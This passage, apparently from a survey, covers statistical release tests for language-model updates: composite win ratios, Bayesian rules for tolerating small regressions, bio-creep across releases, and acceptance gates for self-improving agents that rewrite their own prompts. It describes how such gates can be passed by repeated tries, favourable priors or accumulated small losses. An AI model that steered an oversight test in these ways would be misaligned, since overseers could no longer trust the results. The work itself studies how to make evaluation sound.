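*Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) proposes listing every reasonable order before the results are known and reporting the smallest net benefit among them. Here that would be −3 points, so the developer could not claim that the candidate was better overall. This is a sensible rule for a release test because the people who trained the candidate can't pick the order that favors it, but it may leave many comparisons without a winner.

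### How common each fault is

How much each level affects the result depends on how many pairs are still tied when the comparison reaches it. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) explains that the result therefore depends on how rare the events are and how noisy the measurements are, as well as the stated order.

The choice of prompts can therefore reverse the verdict. Suppose the developer uses harder prompts, on which severe harm is ten times as common but still splits three to one against the candidate. Severe harm now produces 50 wins and 150 losses. If the results on the remaining 800 prompts keep the same proportions, the totals are about 409 wins and 428 losses. The candidate now loses, although neither model has changed.

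A finely graded outcome near the top causes the opposite problem, because it leaves few ties for the levels below to break. In ATTRibute-CM, a blood marker ranked above the distance patients could walk in six minutes, and it contributed 16.3 points of the 27.8-point net benefit. The drug also improved walking, but this affected the result less because few pairs were still tied when walking was compared. Similarly, if a developer put a detailed tone score first, the other three faults would hardly affect the result.

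Researchers can create more ties by requiring a minimum difference for a win. In EMPULSE, a heart failure trial, a patient had to score at least 5 points better than another on a symptom questionnaire to win. Pocock and colleagues report that other thresholds barely changed the p-value, and suspect that the choice usually makes little difference. The threshold could matter more for a language model if most differences in tone are slight. If half of the tone wins and half of the tone losses in the example became ties, the win ratio would be 1.17, with an interval from about 0.98 to 1.39. The candidate would then no longer be significantly better.

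### What to do with ties

The win ratio ignores ties. If the same 445 wins and 355 losses had come from 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the win ratio would still be 1.25, but the net benefit would fall from 9 points to 0.9 and the win odds from 1.20 to 1.02.

Ajufo and colleagues argue that ignoring ties exaggerates a treatment's effect, and they prefer the win odds in most cases. In one heart attack trial, about 71% of pairs were tied, and the win ratio was 1.17 while the win odds were only 1.05. Pocock and colleagues reply that any relative measure needs to be reported with an absolute one, and that reporting the net benefit solves the problem. They think the win odds offer little insight. The net benefit is probably the most useful of the three for a developer, who can read it as extra wins per hundred prompts.

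The number of ties also depends on how the models generate their replies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared several models on 500 questions from real users, with a strong language model as the grader. One compressed model had 11% to 24% more ties against three similar models when each pair shared random numbers for choosing words than when the models generated replies independently. The ranking by average win rate also changed. A developer should therefore fix the sampling method, along with the order of the levels, before the test.

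### Cycles among three models

Pairwise contests can also go around in a circle. Suppose a developer tests three models on equal numbers of medical questions, requests for feedback and requests for personal advice, with these results:

| Prompts | Best replies | Second best | Worst replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Requests for feedback | Model B | Model C | Model A |
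| Personal advice | Model C | Model A | Model B |

Win ratios can be circular. Model A can beat B on two thirds of the prompts while B beats C on two thirds and C beats A on two thirds, which gives a win ratio of 2 in each comparison. A developer could then replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, measure a clear improvement at each update, and end up with the original model.

Comparing models by average grade or behavior rate can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each model has a single average or rate on a fixed set of prompts. A developer that uses win ratios can at least compare each candidate with several earlier models as well as the current one.

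### Setting a margin for a composite

A composite gate also needs a margin, or it would block nearly every unchanged candidate. Medical research has less guidance on this margin than on margins for a single outcome. Pocock and colleagues say that choosing an appropriate margin is a key step in using the win ratio for non-inferiority trials, but leave the details to a later paper. Ajufo and colleagues recommend the win odds or traditional methods for these trials, because ties may be evidence that two treatments are similar.

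Suppose a developer requires evidence that the candidate's win ratio is above 0.9. A ratio of 0.9 means about 42 more losses than wins if the models differ on 800 of 1,000 prompts, but only about 4 more if they differ on 80. A margin of 2 points on the net benefit allows at most 2 more losses than wins per hundred prompts, however often the models differ, but it treats two curt replies the same as two dangerous ones. Users can't tell from either margin how much additional harm the developer is prepared to accept.

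A composite test may also need far more prompts than a test of one behavior, because differences in tone are so common that they add a lot of chance variation to the total. If the models differ on 80% of prompts, ruling out a net loss of 2 points would take about 21,000 prompts by the formula for paired samples. The paired sycophancy test described earlier needed only 1,050, because the models differed on just 4% of prompts. Evans and colleagues cut the planned size of SCOUT-CAP from 800 children to 360 by using DOOR, but the new design looked for a large advantage, a DOOR probability of 60%, instead of ruling out a small loss. Detecting an advantage that large would take about 210 prompts if the models differ on 80% of them.

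### Reporting every level

Hamasaki and colleagues say DOOR should supplement the usual analysis of each outcome, and Pocock and colleagues also recommend reporting conventional results for each component. A developer that reports a composite should therefore publish the wins, losses and ties at every level, with confidence intervals.

It should also publish the behavior rates, because the levels don't show them. In the example, the sycophancy row covers only the 880 prompts on which the models tied on both severe harm and factual error. If the candidate flatters a user in a reply that wins on factual accuracy, the comparison stops before reaching sycophancy. The row shows a net loss of 20 prompts, but the true rise in sycophancy could be much larger or smaller.

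A developer could still use a composite for part of a release decision, by setting strict separate tests for severe harm and factual errors and ranking only milder faults, such as an overly formal tone or excessive length. Trading one mild fault for another is reasonable, and the separate tests would prevent improvements in tone from offsetting a dangerous reply.

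## Bayesian rules for accepting a small regression

A Bayesian rule accounts for how serious each loss is, whereas a win ratio counts losses without weighing them. The rule starts from the probability, given the test results and the developer's prior knowledge, that the candidate's regression is smaller than the margin. It then compares the expected harm of releasing the candidate with that of blocking it. AI researchers already use Bayesian methods to estimate how well models perform, but the release rules below come from medicine and industrial quality control.

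### How probable it is that the loss is small

In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what the tester believes about a rate before the test, and a posterior combines the prior with the data. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If a model then gives s sycophantic replies in n, the posterior for its rate is a beta distribution:

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

Suppose the current model gives 50 sycophantic replies in 1,000 and the candidate gives 60 in a separate 1,000. A computer draws a rate at random from each model's posterior, subtracts the current model's rate from the candidate's to get d, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which d is below the 2-point margin is the probability that the candidate's loss is below the margin. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives short code for comparing two models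 this way.

The probability that d is below the 2-point margin is about 84%. The probability that the candidate is worse at all is also about 84%, because the observed rise of 1 point is halfway between zero and the margin. The 95% interval for d runs from −1.0 to +3.0 points. Its upper end is above the margin, so the candidate does not pass the standard test.

With 1,000 replies per model, a flat prior has little effect on the result unless the behavior is rare. The prior acts like one extra bad reply and one extra good one, so if a behavior occurs once in 1,000 replies, the prior roughly doubles its estimated rate. Bayesian intervals help more in small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Bayesian intervals and the score interval did better.

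### Deriving the cutoff from two costs

The developer now has to decide whether 84% is high enough. Let P be the probability that the loss is below the margin. The expected cost of each decision is

release: (cost of a false pass) × (1 − P)

block: (cost of a false block) × P

Releasing is cheaper when

P > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false block)

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide when to approve a manufacturing process. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, P must be above 90%, and the candidate fails. If it is only four times as bad, P must be above 80%, and the candidate passes.

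With a flat prior and a large sample, a cutoff of 97.5% gives nearly the same decisions as the standard test. A developer using the standard test is therefore acting as if a false pass were 39 times as bad as a false block. That may be reasonable when the regression is validating harmful plans, but it is harder to defend when the regression is an overly formal tone. The table shows how often candidates pass at each cutoff with 1,000 replies per model.

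| True d (points) | Cutoff 80% | Cutoff 90% | Cutoff 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| +1 | 56% | 38% | 16% |
| +2 | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| +3 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

The lower cutoffs pass more good candidates, but also more bad ones. The developer also has a stake in the ratio of harm assigned to a false pass versus a false block, because a false block mostly hurts the developer, while a false pass mostly hurts users. It could publish the ratio at which the decision changes, which here is about five to one. Readers who think a false pass is more than five times as bad as a false block would then know they disagree with the release.

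### Counting how large the loss may be

The two-cost rule assigns no penalty to a loss of 1.9 points and treats a loss of 10 points as no worse than one of 2.1. An expected-loss rule instead assigns a penalty to every possible value of d, averages those penalties over the posterior, and compares the average with the value of the candidate's gains elsewhere.

Suppose each extra percentage point of sycophancy adds 1 unit of loss up to the margin and 5 units beyond it, while each point of improvement subtracts 1 unit. If the current model gives 50 sycophantic replies in 1,000 and the candidate gives 60, the expected loss from release is about 1.4 units. The developer should release the candidate if its better coding is worth 1.5 units. With the same observed rates from only 200 replies per model, the expected loss would be about 3.1 units, because a large increase in sycophancy would be more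 plausible, and the developer should not release it. With 10,000 replies per model, the expected loss would be about 1.0 unit.

This penalty for uncertainty depends on the loss rising more steeply beyond the margin. If every point added the same loss, the expected loss would be about 1 unit in all three tests, and the rule would not account for the greater uncertainty in the smallest test.

When an update affects several behaviors, the developer can add up their expected losses, and the sum is correct even if the behaviors are correlated. Like a composite ranking, this lets an improvement in one behavior offset a regression in another, but the developer has to state how much improvement makes up for a given regression.

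### When more testing is worth the delay

A developer can also postpone the decision. *Familial inference* (2022) allows for this by assigning a loss of 20 to a wrong verdict and a loss of 1 to giving no verdict. It is then best to give a verdict only when one hypothesis has a probability above 95%. But a fixed loss for waiting doesn't reflect how likely new data are to change the decision.

Suppose a false pass would cost $4 million and a false block $1 million. Releasing the candidate now has an expected cost of about $650,000, and blocking it about $840,000. If the developer first tests another 4,000 replies per model and then chooses the option with the lower expected cost, the expected cost of a wrong decision falls to about $190,000. This is about $460,000 less than releasing now, so the test is worth running if grading and delay together cost less than that. Testing 20,000 more replies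 per model instead of 4,000 would lower the expected cost only to about $80,000, so the additional 16,000 are worth much less than the first 4,000.

The developer can also choose which prompts to run again. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompts in a fixed set have a pass rate above a threshold. After each reply, the method selects the prompt whose next reply should reduce the uncertainty most. It needed 43% to 44% fewer replies on two sets of agent tasks, but offered little advantage when measuring refusals of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of those prompts in the same way. Many release tests of safety behavior probably resemble the refusal test.

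### Priors based on past updates

A developer that has tested many updates can use their results to form a prior for the next one. Suppose past updates changed the sycophancy rate by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table applies that prior and three others to the same test results.

| Prior for d | Probability that the loss is below 2 points, before the test | After the test |
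|---|---|---|
| Flat prior for each model's rate | 52% | 84% |
| Past updates: average 0, standard deviation 1 point | 98% | 98% |
| Past updates, discounted: average 0, standard deviation 2 points | 84% | 91% |
| Skeptical: average 2, standard deviation 1 point | 50% | 75% |

With the undiscounted prior, the candidate would pass at any of the three cutoffs before anyone had tested it. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the same problem in trials of children's drugs. If researchers use results from adults without discounting them, the adult data alone may meet the criteria for success, regardless of the results in children.

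A prior can be judged by its effective sample size, the number of observations it is equivalent to. The undiscounted prior is equivalent to about 950 replies per model, nearly as many as in the test itself. Doubling its standard deviation reduces that to about 240.

With a mixture prior, the discount depends on the data. Suppose the developer puts 50% of the weight on the past-updates prior and 50% on a vague prior with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the candidate's observed rise is 1 point, the weight on the past-updates prior increases to about 74%, but if the rise is 4 points, it falls to about 12% because such a result is unlikely under that prior.

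Data on the current model's rate are safer to reuse than data on past changes. If the developer already had 10,000 replies from the current model, 5% of them sycophantic, adding them would raise the probability in the example from 84% to about 90%. This assumes that the prompts and the grader have not changed, so running the current model again is usually safer.

### Sharing information across behaviors and prompts

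A hierarchical model estimates many related quantities together. For a release test, it could treat the true changes in 20 behaviors as draws from one distribution and pull each estimate toward their average:

adjusted change = w × observed change + (1 − w) × average change

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across behaviors, and SE is the standard error for one behavior. Noisier estimates shrink more toward the average.

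This corrects for the fact that some of 20 unchanged behaviors will look worse by chance, but it can also hide a real regression. Suppose the average change is zero, τ is 0.5 points and each standard error is 1 point. A behavior with an observed rise of 3 points has an adjusted rise of only 0.6 points, and the probability that its true rise is below 2 points is over 99%. Using only that behavior's data, the probability would be 16%. A distribution that allows for occasional large changes would shrink this result less.

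The model also assumes that the developer had no reason to expect one behavior to change more than another. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that should work better in patients whose tumors have its molecular target. Similarly, if an update rewards warmth, the developer should expect sycophancy to change more than arithmetic errors, so it should not treat the two alike.

Hierarchical models are better established for grouping prompts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents software that groups answers by question, subject and model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all questions was close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions, while HiBayES put the overall score halfway between the two.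 Neither is necessarily right for a release test, where the weights should match the mix of prompts in the estimand.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that ignoring such groups can produce spurious differences between models. Hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent test with little data. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts automatically by similarity and report average errors 4% to 73% smaller on tests of resistance to attack.

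HiBayES is less suitable for showing that a candidate is no worse. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose the current model gives 500 sycophantic replies in 10,000 (interval 4.6% to 5.4%) and the candidate gives 3 in 50 (interval roughly 2% to 15%). They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the candidate's rate could be almost three times as high. The rule has no margin and is easier to satisfy with a smaller test. Calculating the posterior probability that d is below the margin would avoid this problem.

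### Including uncertainty about the grader

A posterior based on a grader's verdicts describes how often the grader flags the behavior, which may differ from how often the behavior occurs. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) treats each grader's sensitivity and specificity as unknown and estimates a posterior for each. It also allows for disagreement among the human labelers.

A developer can do this by drawing values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity along with the two flag rates, correcting the flag rates with those values, and repeating the process thousands of times. The earlier grader, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag about 88 of the current model's replies and 95 of the candidate's. The probability that the loss is below 2 points is then about 73%, down from 84% with perfect grading. Most of the drop comes from the noise that false flags add.

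Grading more replies will not remove uncertainty about whether the grader's false-flag rate differs between the two models. Suppose the possible difference has a standard deviation of 1 point and the corrected rise is 1 point. Even with unlimited graded replies, the probability could not exceed about 79%, so the candidate would miss the 80% cutoff. Only human labels of both models' replies could raise the probability further. A prior for the grader based on earlier models should be wide because, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns, error rates do not generally carry over from one agent to another.

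### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA released its draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026. The comment period ended on March 13 (BioPharm International, 2026), and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), a June newsletter, still called it a draft. The draft guidance describes three ways to set the cutoff. Researchers can choose a cutoff that keeps the false-positive rate at the usual 2.5%, decide directly what probability of error is acceptable, or minimize expected loss.

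A Bayesian analysis supported the FDA's 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The primary analysis of Rebyota's main trial included data from an earlier trial. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the draft permits Bayesian methods but also asks companies to justify their priors and success criteria and to show in advance how the design would perform.

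AI companies have used these methods too, though not necessarily to decide on releases. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) uses Bayesian hierarchical models to compare AI tutors, because each participant and expert assessed several systems.

### Who chooses the prior

A developer that wants to release its model could choose a prior that makes release likely. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is an explicit assumption, which others can inspect and criticize. That helps only if the developer publishes the prior and fixes it before the test. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, recommends basing priors on empirical research rather than individual experts' opinions, and reporting an analysis without the informative prior. In the example, readers would then see both the 98% and the 84%.

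A prior chosen in good faith can still be wrong. A developer that builds its prior only from released updates will underestimate how often updates go badly, because it leaves out the candidates it blocked, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The prior should include every candidate the developer tested. Past updates are also a poorer guide when the developer uses a new training method, such as the reward signal OpenAI added in April 2025.

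A skeptical prior guards against both problems. In the example, it gives the candidate a 75% chance of being within the margin, which is below both cost-based cutoffs. The FDA says skeptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development but may suit a field with many past failures. A developer could use one after a failed release or a major change in training to require stronger data before accepting that the new model is safe.

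### False passes in the long run

An informative prior can greatly increase the false-pass rate. With the undiscounted prior and a 90% cutoff, a candidate exactly 2 points worse than the current model would pass about 60% of the time, compared with 10% under a flat prior. With the skeptical prior, that candidate would pass about 5% of the time, but a candidate as good as the current model would pass only 59% of the time, down from 78% under the flat prior.

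Some statisticians think the false-positive rate is the wrong error rate to control. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, points out that it is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, not the chance that a positive result is wrong. Viele, in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, accepts that borrowing past control data cannot increase power if researchers keep the usual false-positive rate, but argues that borrowing can be better if the goal is fewer false conclusions.

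The false-pass rate can be very different from the share of releases that are mistakes. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates with a flat prior and an 80% cutoff, which gives a false-pass rate of 20% for candidates exactly 2 points worse than the current model. If 80 candidates are as good as the current model and 20 are 2 points worse, about 71 good candidates and 4 bad ones will pass, so 5% of the releases will be mistakes. If 20 are as good and 80 are 2 points worse, about 18 good candidates and 16 bad ones will pass, so 47% of the releases will be mistakes.

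Harrell's measure is closer to what users experience, but it depends on how many candidates are bad, the number a developer is most likely to underestimate. The false-pass rate doesn't depend on that number, so it is a better basis for a release gate. A rule that passes 60% of candidates at the margin gives users little protection, even if the developer sincerely believes its prior.

Before using a Bayesian rule, the developer should therefore simulate thousands of tests at each of several values of the true loss and count how often the candidate passes. The simulations should include cases where the prior is wrong and should follow the planned stopping rule. For example, with a flat prior and a 97.5% cutoff, a developer that checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first pass would release a candidate whose true loss equals the margin about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5%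 for a single check. If the simulated rate is too high, the developer can raise the cutoff, discount the prior or collect more replies.

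## How tolerated losses accumulate over many updates

Every release test with a margin lets through some candidates that are slightly worse than the current model. Once the developer releases one of them, it becomes the current model, and the next candidate may be slightly worse again. After enough updates, the model can be far more sycophantic than the original, even though every release passed its test.

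Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Drug B may be non-inferior to drug A, and C to B, while C is clearly worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, warns that small losses can go unnoticed across generations of drugs if each trial compares a new drug only with the previous one. In the worst case, the last drug is no better than a placebo.

### How often bio-creep happens

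Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated 1,000 chains of 11 trials for each set of assumptions. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. Each later trial compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one that had looked most effective, and required the new drug to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect. The table shows the highest rates they found.

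| Simulated conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6% | 1% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13% | 3% |
| That share falls steadily | 16% | 5% |
| That share falls, and researchers ignore uncertainty about the older drug's effect | 48% | 36% |

Under most assumptions the rates were much lower, and Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that bio-creep is rare unless drugs' effects change between trials.

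They also found that when new drugs were on average slightly worse than the standard drug at the time, 23% of chains approved an ineffective drug, even with the correct analysis. When the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed, none did. This result is more worrying for language models because AI developers often build a candidate from the current model or its training recipe, so the candidate's quality probably depends on the current model's.

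Faulty trials make bio-creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, a grader that misses flattery makes a release test more likely to pass a model that flatters more than its predecessor.

### Twelve updates with a 1-point margin

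Suppose a developer uses a 1-point margin and tests about 10,000 replies per model, enough to give an equally good candidate a 90% chance of passing. A candidate that is truly half a point worse then passes about 37% of the time. If twelve such candidates pass in succession, the sycophancy rate rises from 5% to 11%.

None of the twelve updates is a false pass, because each true loss is smaller than the margin. More data would make the problem worse, because with 40,000 replies per model, a candidate half a point worse would pass about 90% of the time.

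Whether the sycophancy rate rises, and how fast, depends on the candidate updates. If their true changes average zero, with a standard deviation of half a point, each released update lowers the rate by about 0.2 points on average, because the test blocks more of the bad candidates. But if training pushes toward flattery and the average candidate is half a point worse, each release adds about 0.1 points, or 1.3 points over twelve releases.

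### Approving changes to medical software

In 2019, the FDA proposed letting companies update medical machine-learning software under a preapproved plan, without a new review of each change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for such plans. The software sorted patients into two groups, and a change had to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with a 5-point margin, and better on at least one.

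In one simulation, each proposed change lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. A rule that compared each proposal with the last approved version let sensitivity fall from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over about nine approved changes. Comparing each proposal with the original version kept both at about 78%.

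In another simulation, proposed updates first improved and then alternated between declining and improving. Comparing each proposal with the original version worked poorly here, because the original's sensitivity was only about 70%, so proposals much worse than the current version could pass. Final sensitivity was 74.9% under this rule and 80.1% when proposals were compared with the last approved version.

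Feng and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, which worked well in both simulations. They also limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. One variant allowed more approvals after the company proved a real improvement. These policies were slower to approve large improvements, and could not control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. For longer periods, Feng and colleagues suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years.

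### Limiting the total loss

The table compares several rules over twelve releases, starting from a sycophancy rate of 5%. It assumes 90% power, no false passes and, unless stated otherwise, a 1-point margin.

| Rule | Highest rate allowed | Replies per model at the twelfth release | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the current model only | 17% | 10,000 | Losses add up |
| Also compare with the original model | 6% | 10,000 | Later improvements can be lost |
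| Also compare with the best earlier model | 1 point above the lowest rate reached | 10,000 | Blocks more updates |
| Divide a total loss of 1 point equally among the releases | 6% | 1.4 million | Too many replies |
| Start with a half-point margin and halve it each time | 6% | 170 billion | Impossible after a few releases |
| Require a proven improvement at every fourth release | 8% | 9,000, to show a 1-point improvement | Blocks releases when no improvement is available |

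Dividing the total allowed loss among releases requires large test samples, because the developer has to rule out a tiny loss each time. Comparing a candidate directly with the original model measures the total loss in one step. A developer can therefore limit losses to 1 point a year by testing each candidate against the model it had at the start of the year. Because the candidate must pass both this test and the one against the current model, the extra test needs no correction for false passes.

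Requiring an occasional improvement is useful when a behavior is still too common, but if the behavior is already rare, the requirement could block every fourth release because there is nothing left to improve.

### The TAME experiments

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies what each update should be compared against in systems that improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their own prompts. Its method checks each category of task against an "anchor", which can be the current version, the starting version or the best level reached so far. Losses can accumulate when the anchor is the current version, but the paper proves that with either of the other two, a category's total loss stays within the tolerance plus estimation error, however many updates the system accepts.

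In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote a system prompt shared by six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task. Five rules were each tested in 15 runs of 50 decisions. Three of the rules compared accuracy in each category with an anchor, which was the starting level, the best level or the current version, and tolerated a loss of 5 points. Under the two rules without an anchor, accuracy in some category fell more than 20 points below its start in 13 of 30 runs. No category fell that far in any of the 45 runs with an anchor.

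The runs accepted only about four updates each under the current-version anchor, too few to show losses building up. Losses did build up in simulations of 300 decisions. When improvements in one category often hurt another, 20% to 58% of simulated runs with the current-version anchor lost more than 20 points in some category, compared with under 1% with the other two anchors. The starting anchor still allowed large losses of later gains, as in the medical software simulations.

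All 13 losses in the language model runs had disappeared by the final prompt. A developer that checked only the last version would have missed them, although users would have encountered them in earlier versions. Protecting against losses also reduced the gain in average accuracy, from 44 points under the rule that accepted any higher score to 37 with the starting anchor and 34 with the best-level anchor.

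A second experiment tested what Hamm and Zhang call a margin, meaning a minimum gain in average accuracy. This is nearly the opposite of a non-inferiority margin. The experiment ran each of three rules 10 times, with 100 decisions per run, starting from a prompt that was already good. With no minimum gain, average accuracy fell more than 2 points below an earlier level at some point in 7 of the 10 runs. With a minimum of one or two standard errors, no run had a drop that large. The one-standard-error rule kept nearly all the improvement, while the two-standard-error rule lost about two thirds of it.

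These experiments used one small model and tasks with definite answers. The guarantees also require the evaluation to stay the same, which is unlikely over a year of chat model updates.

### When the test itself changes

A new grader can change a model's score even if the model behaves as before, so neither the original model's old score nor a fixed ceiling, such as 6%, is a safe reference. The developer therefore has to rerun the original model alongside the candidate, using the same new prompts, grader and definition of sycophancy. The developer should also check the grader's accuracy on both models, since their styles may differ more than those of two successive models.

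Rerunning both models is not enough when the policy has changed since the original was trained. For example, a new policy might say that advice about quitting a job must mention the loss of health insurance. If the original model, which never learned this rule, breaks it in 15% of replies, a 1-point margin against the original would allow a rate of almost 16%. That behavior needs a new reference, probably the first model trained under the new policy that the developer considers acceptable.

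Each change of reference can also restart the loss budget. A developer that adopts a new reference every year and allows a 1-point loss each time could lose 5 points in five years. To prevent this, the developer can test the old and new references side by side and subtract any loss between them from the new budget.

Changing data also weakens automatic approval rules. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that earlier methods against bio-creep control errors only if the data distribution stays constant. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose relative performance kept changing, one of their own policies ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating.

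### Trying many candidates

A developer may train several candidates and release whichever passes. If it tests ten on separate data and each is worse by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

If ten candidates share the same replies from the current model but otherwise have independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. Smaller losses are much more likely to pass. Among five independently tested candidates that are each worse by half the margin, at least one passes about 90% of the time.

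A developer needs to correct for multiple testing when many candidates get a chance to pass, but not when a single candidate has to pass on every behavior. With ten candidates, the developer can test each at a 0.25% error rate, which takes about 1.6 times as many replies. Choosing the best candidate on one set of prompts, then running the release test only on that candidate with fresh prompts, needs fewer replies. If that candidate fails and the developer tries another, the second attempt also counts toward the correction, so the developer needs to record every attempt.

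In a third experiment by Hamm and Zhang, repeated selection on the same set of questions, with 10 per category, overstated the gain in accuracy by 6.8 points when the model rewriting the prompt could see the questions and by 4.6 points when it could not. Each figure is an average over 20 runs. With 40 questions per category, the overstatement was about 1 point in both cases.

### Checking results every day

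Checking a single candidate repeatedly causes the same problem. If a developer checks at 20 equal intervals and stops at the first pass, a candidate worse by exactly the margin passes about 12% of the time. With unlimited checking, it would eventually pass.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee no matter how often the developer checks the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate's loss is smaller than the margin, at odds that would be fair if the loss were exactly the margin. If the loss is at least that large, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The candidate passes as soon as the gambler reaches $40.

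A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible value of d. It gives an interval after each new reply, and the whole series of intervals contains the true value with 95% probability. For large samples, one common version extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

σ × √( (n + r) × ln( (n + r) / (0.0025r) ) ) / n

Here n is the number of replies per model, σ is the standard deviation of a single difference between the models' results, and r is a constant that determines when the interval is most efficient. With a 5% rate for both models and r set to 300, 2,500 separate replies per model give an interval of plus or minus 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary interval. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1.2 points takes about 6,000 replies per model.

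Stopping early when a candidate is clearly good saves some of these extra replies. If five planned checks are enough, the developer can use 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96, which requires at most about 21% more replies for the same power. Continuous checking is more useful during a gradual rollout, when results arrive every day. DISCERN, the label-saving method described earlier, uses confidence sequences and can share one error budget across a series of releases.

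In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) use the betting method in TRUST, a rule for accepting updates to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. They tolerated a loss of up to 10 points per update and set one error budget for 30 proposed updates, so that on average at most 30% of accepted updates could exceed that loss. In practice, 2.8% of accepted updates failed to improve the agent, compared with 46% when any update with a higher score was accepted.

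Two stricter rules limited the chance of accepting any harmful update during a run. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all 30 runs. TRUST avoids blocking nearly every update, but Hamm and Zhang point out that losses below 10 points can still accumulate because its budget does not count them.

### Reusing the prompts that selected the current model

A developer that chose its current model by testing several on the same prompts can save money by reusing that model's results and running only the candidate. But the current model may have scored highest partly by luck, so its score on those prompts is probably too high.

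Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that this luck can make a false claim of improvement less likely, because it raises the score the candidate has to beat. They prove that a one-sided McNemar test on the reused results keeps the rate of such claims at or below 5% if the prompts are independent, the scores are yes-or-no, and the developer fixed the training recipe without looking at the results. With a budget of 256 new replies, reuse gives 256 pairs instead of 128.

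The guarantee may not hold for a non-inferiority test. Without a margin, if an update is no better than the current model, each discordant pair has at most a 50% chance of favoring the update, and selection by luck can only lower that chance. With a margin, the expected split depends on the number of discordant pairs, which selection can change.

Chen and Li construct a case in which the bias reverses and reuse makes a worse update look slightly better than it is, by at most 0.002 points for a true loss of 2 points on 1,000 prompts. Reuse therefore doesn't always err on the safe side, and a non-inferiority test would need its own proof.

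If the developer also uses the old prompts to choose the candidate, even claims of improvement are no longer protected. In another of their examples, picking the better of two updates on a 19-question set raised the rate of false claims from 2.8% to 5.3%, above the 5% limit. Their guarantee also covers only one update at a time. For a release test with a margin, the developer should therefore run both models on prompts it did not use to choose either one.
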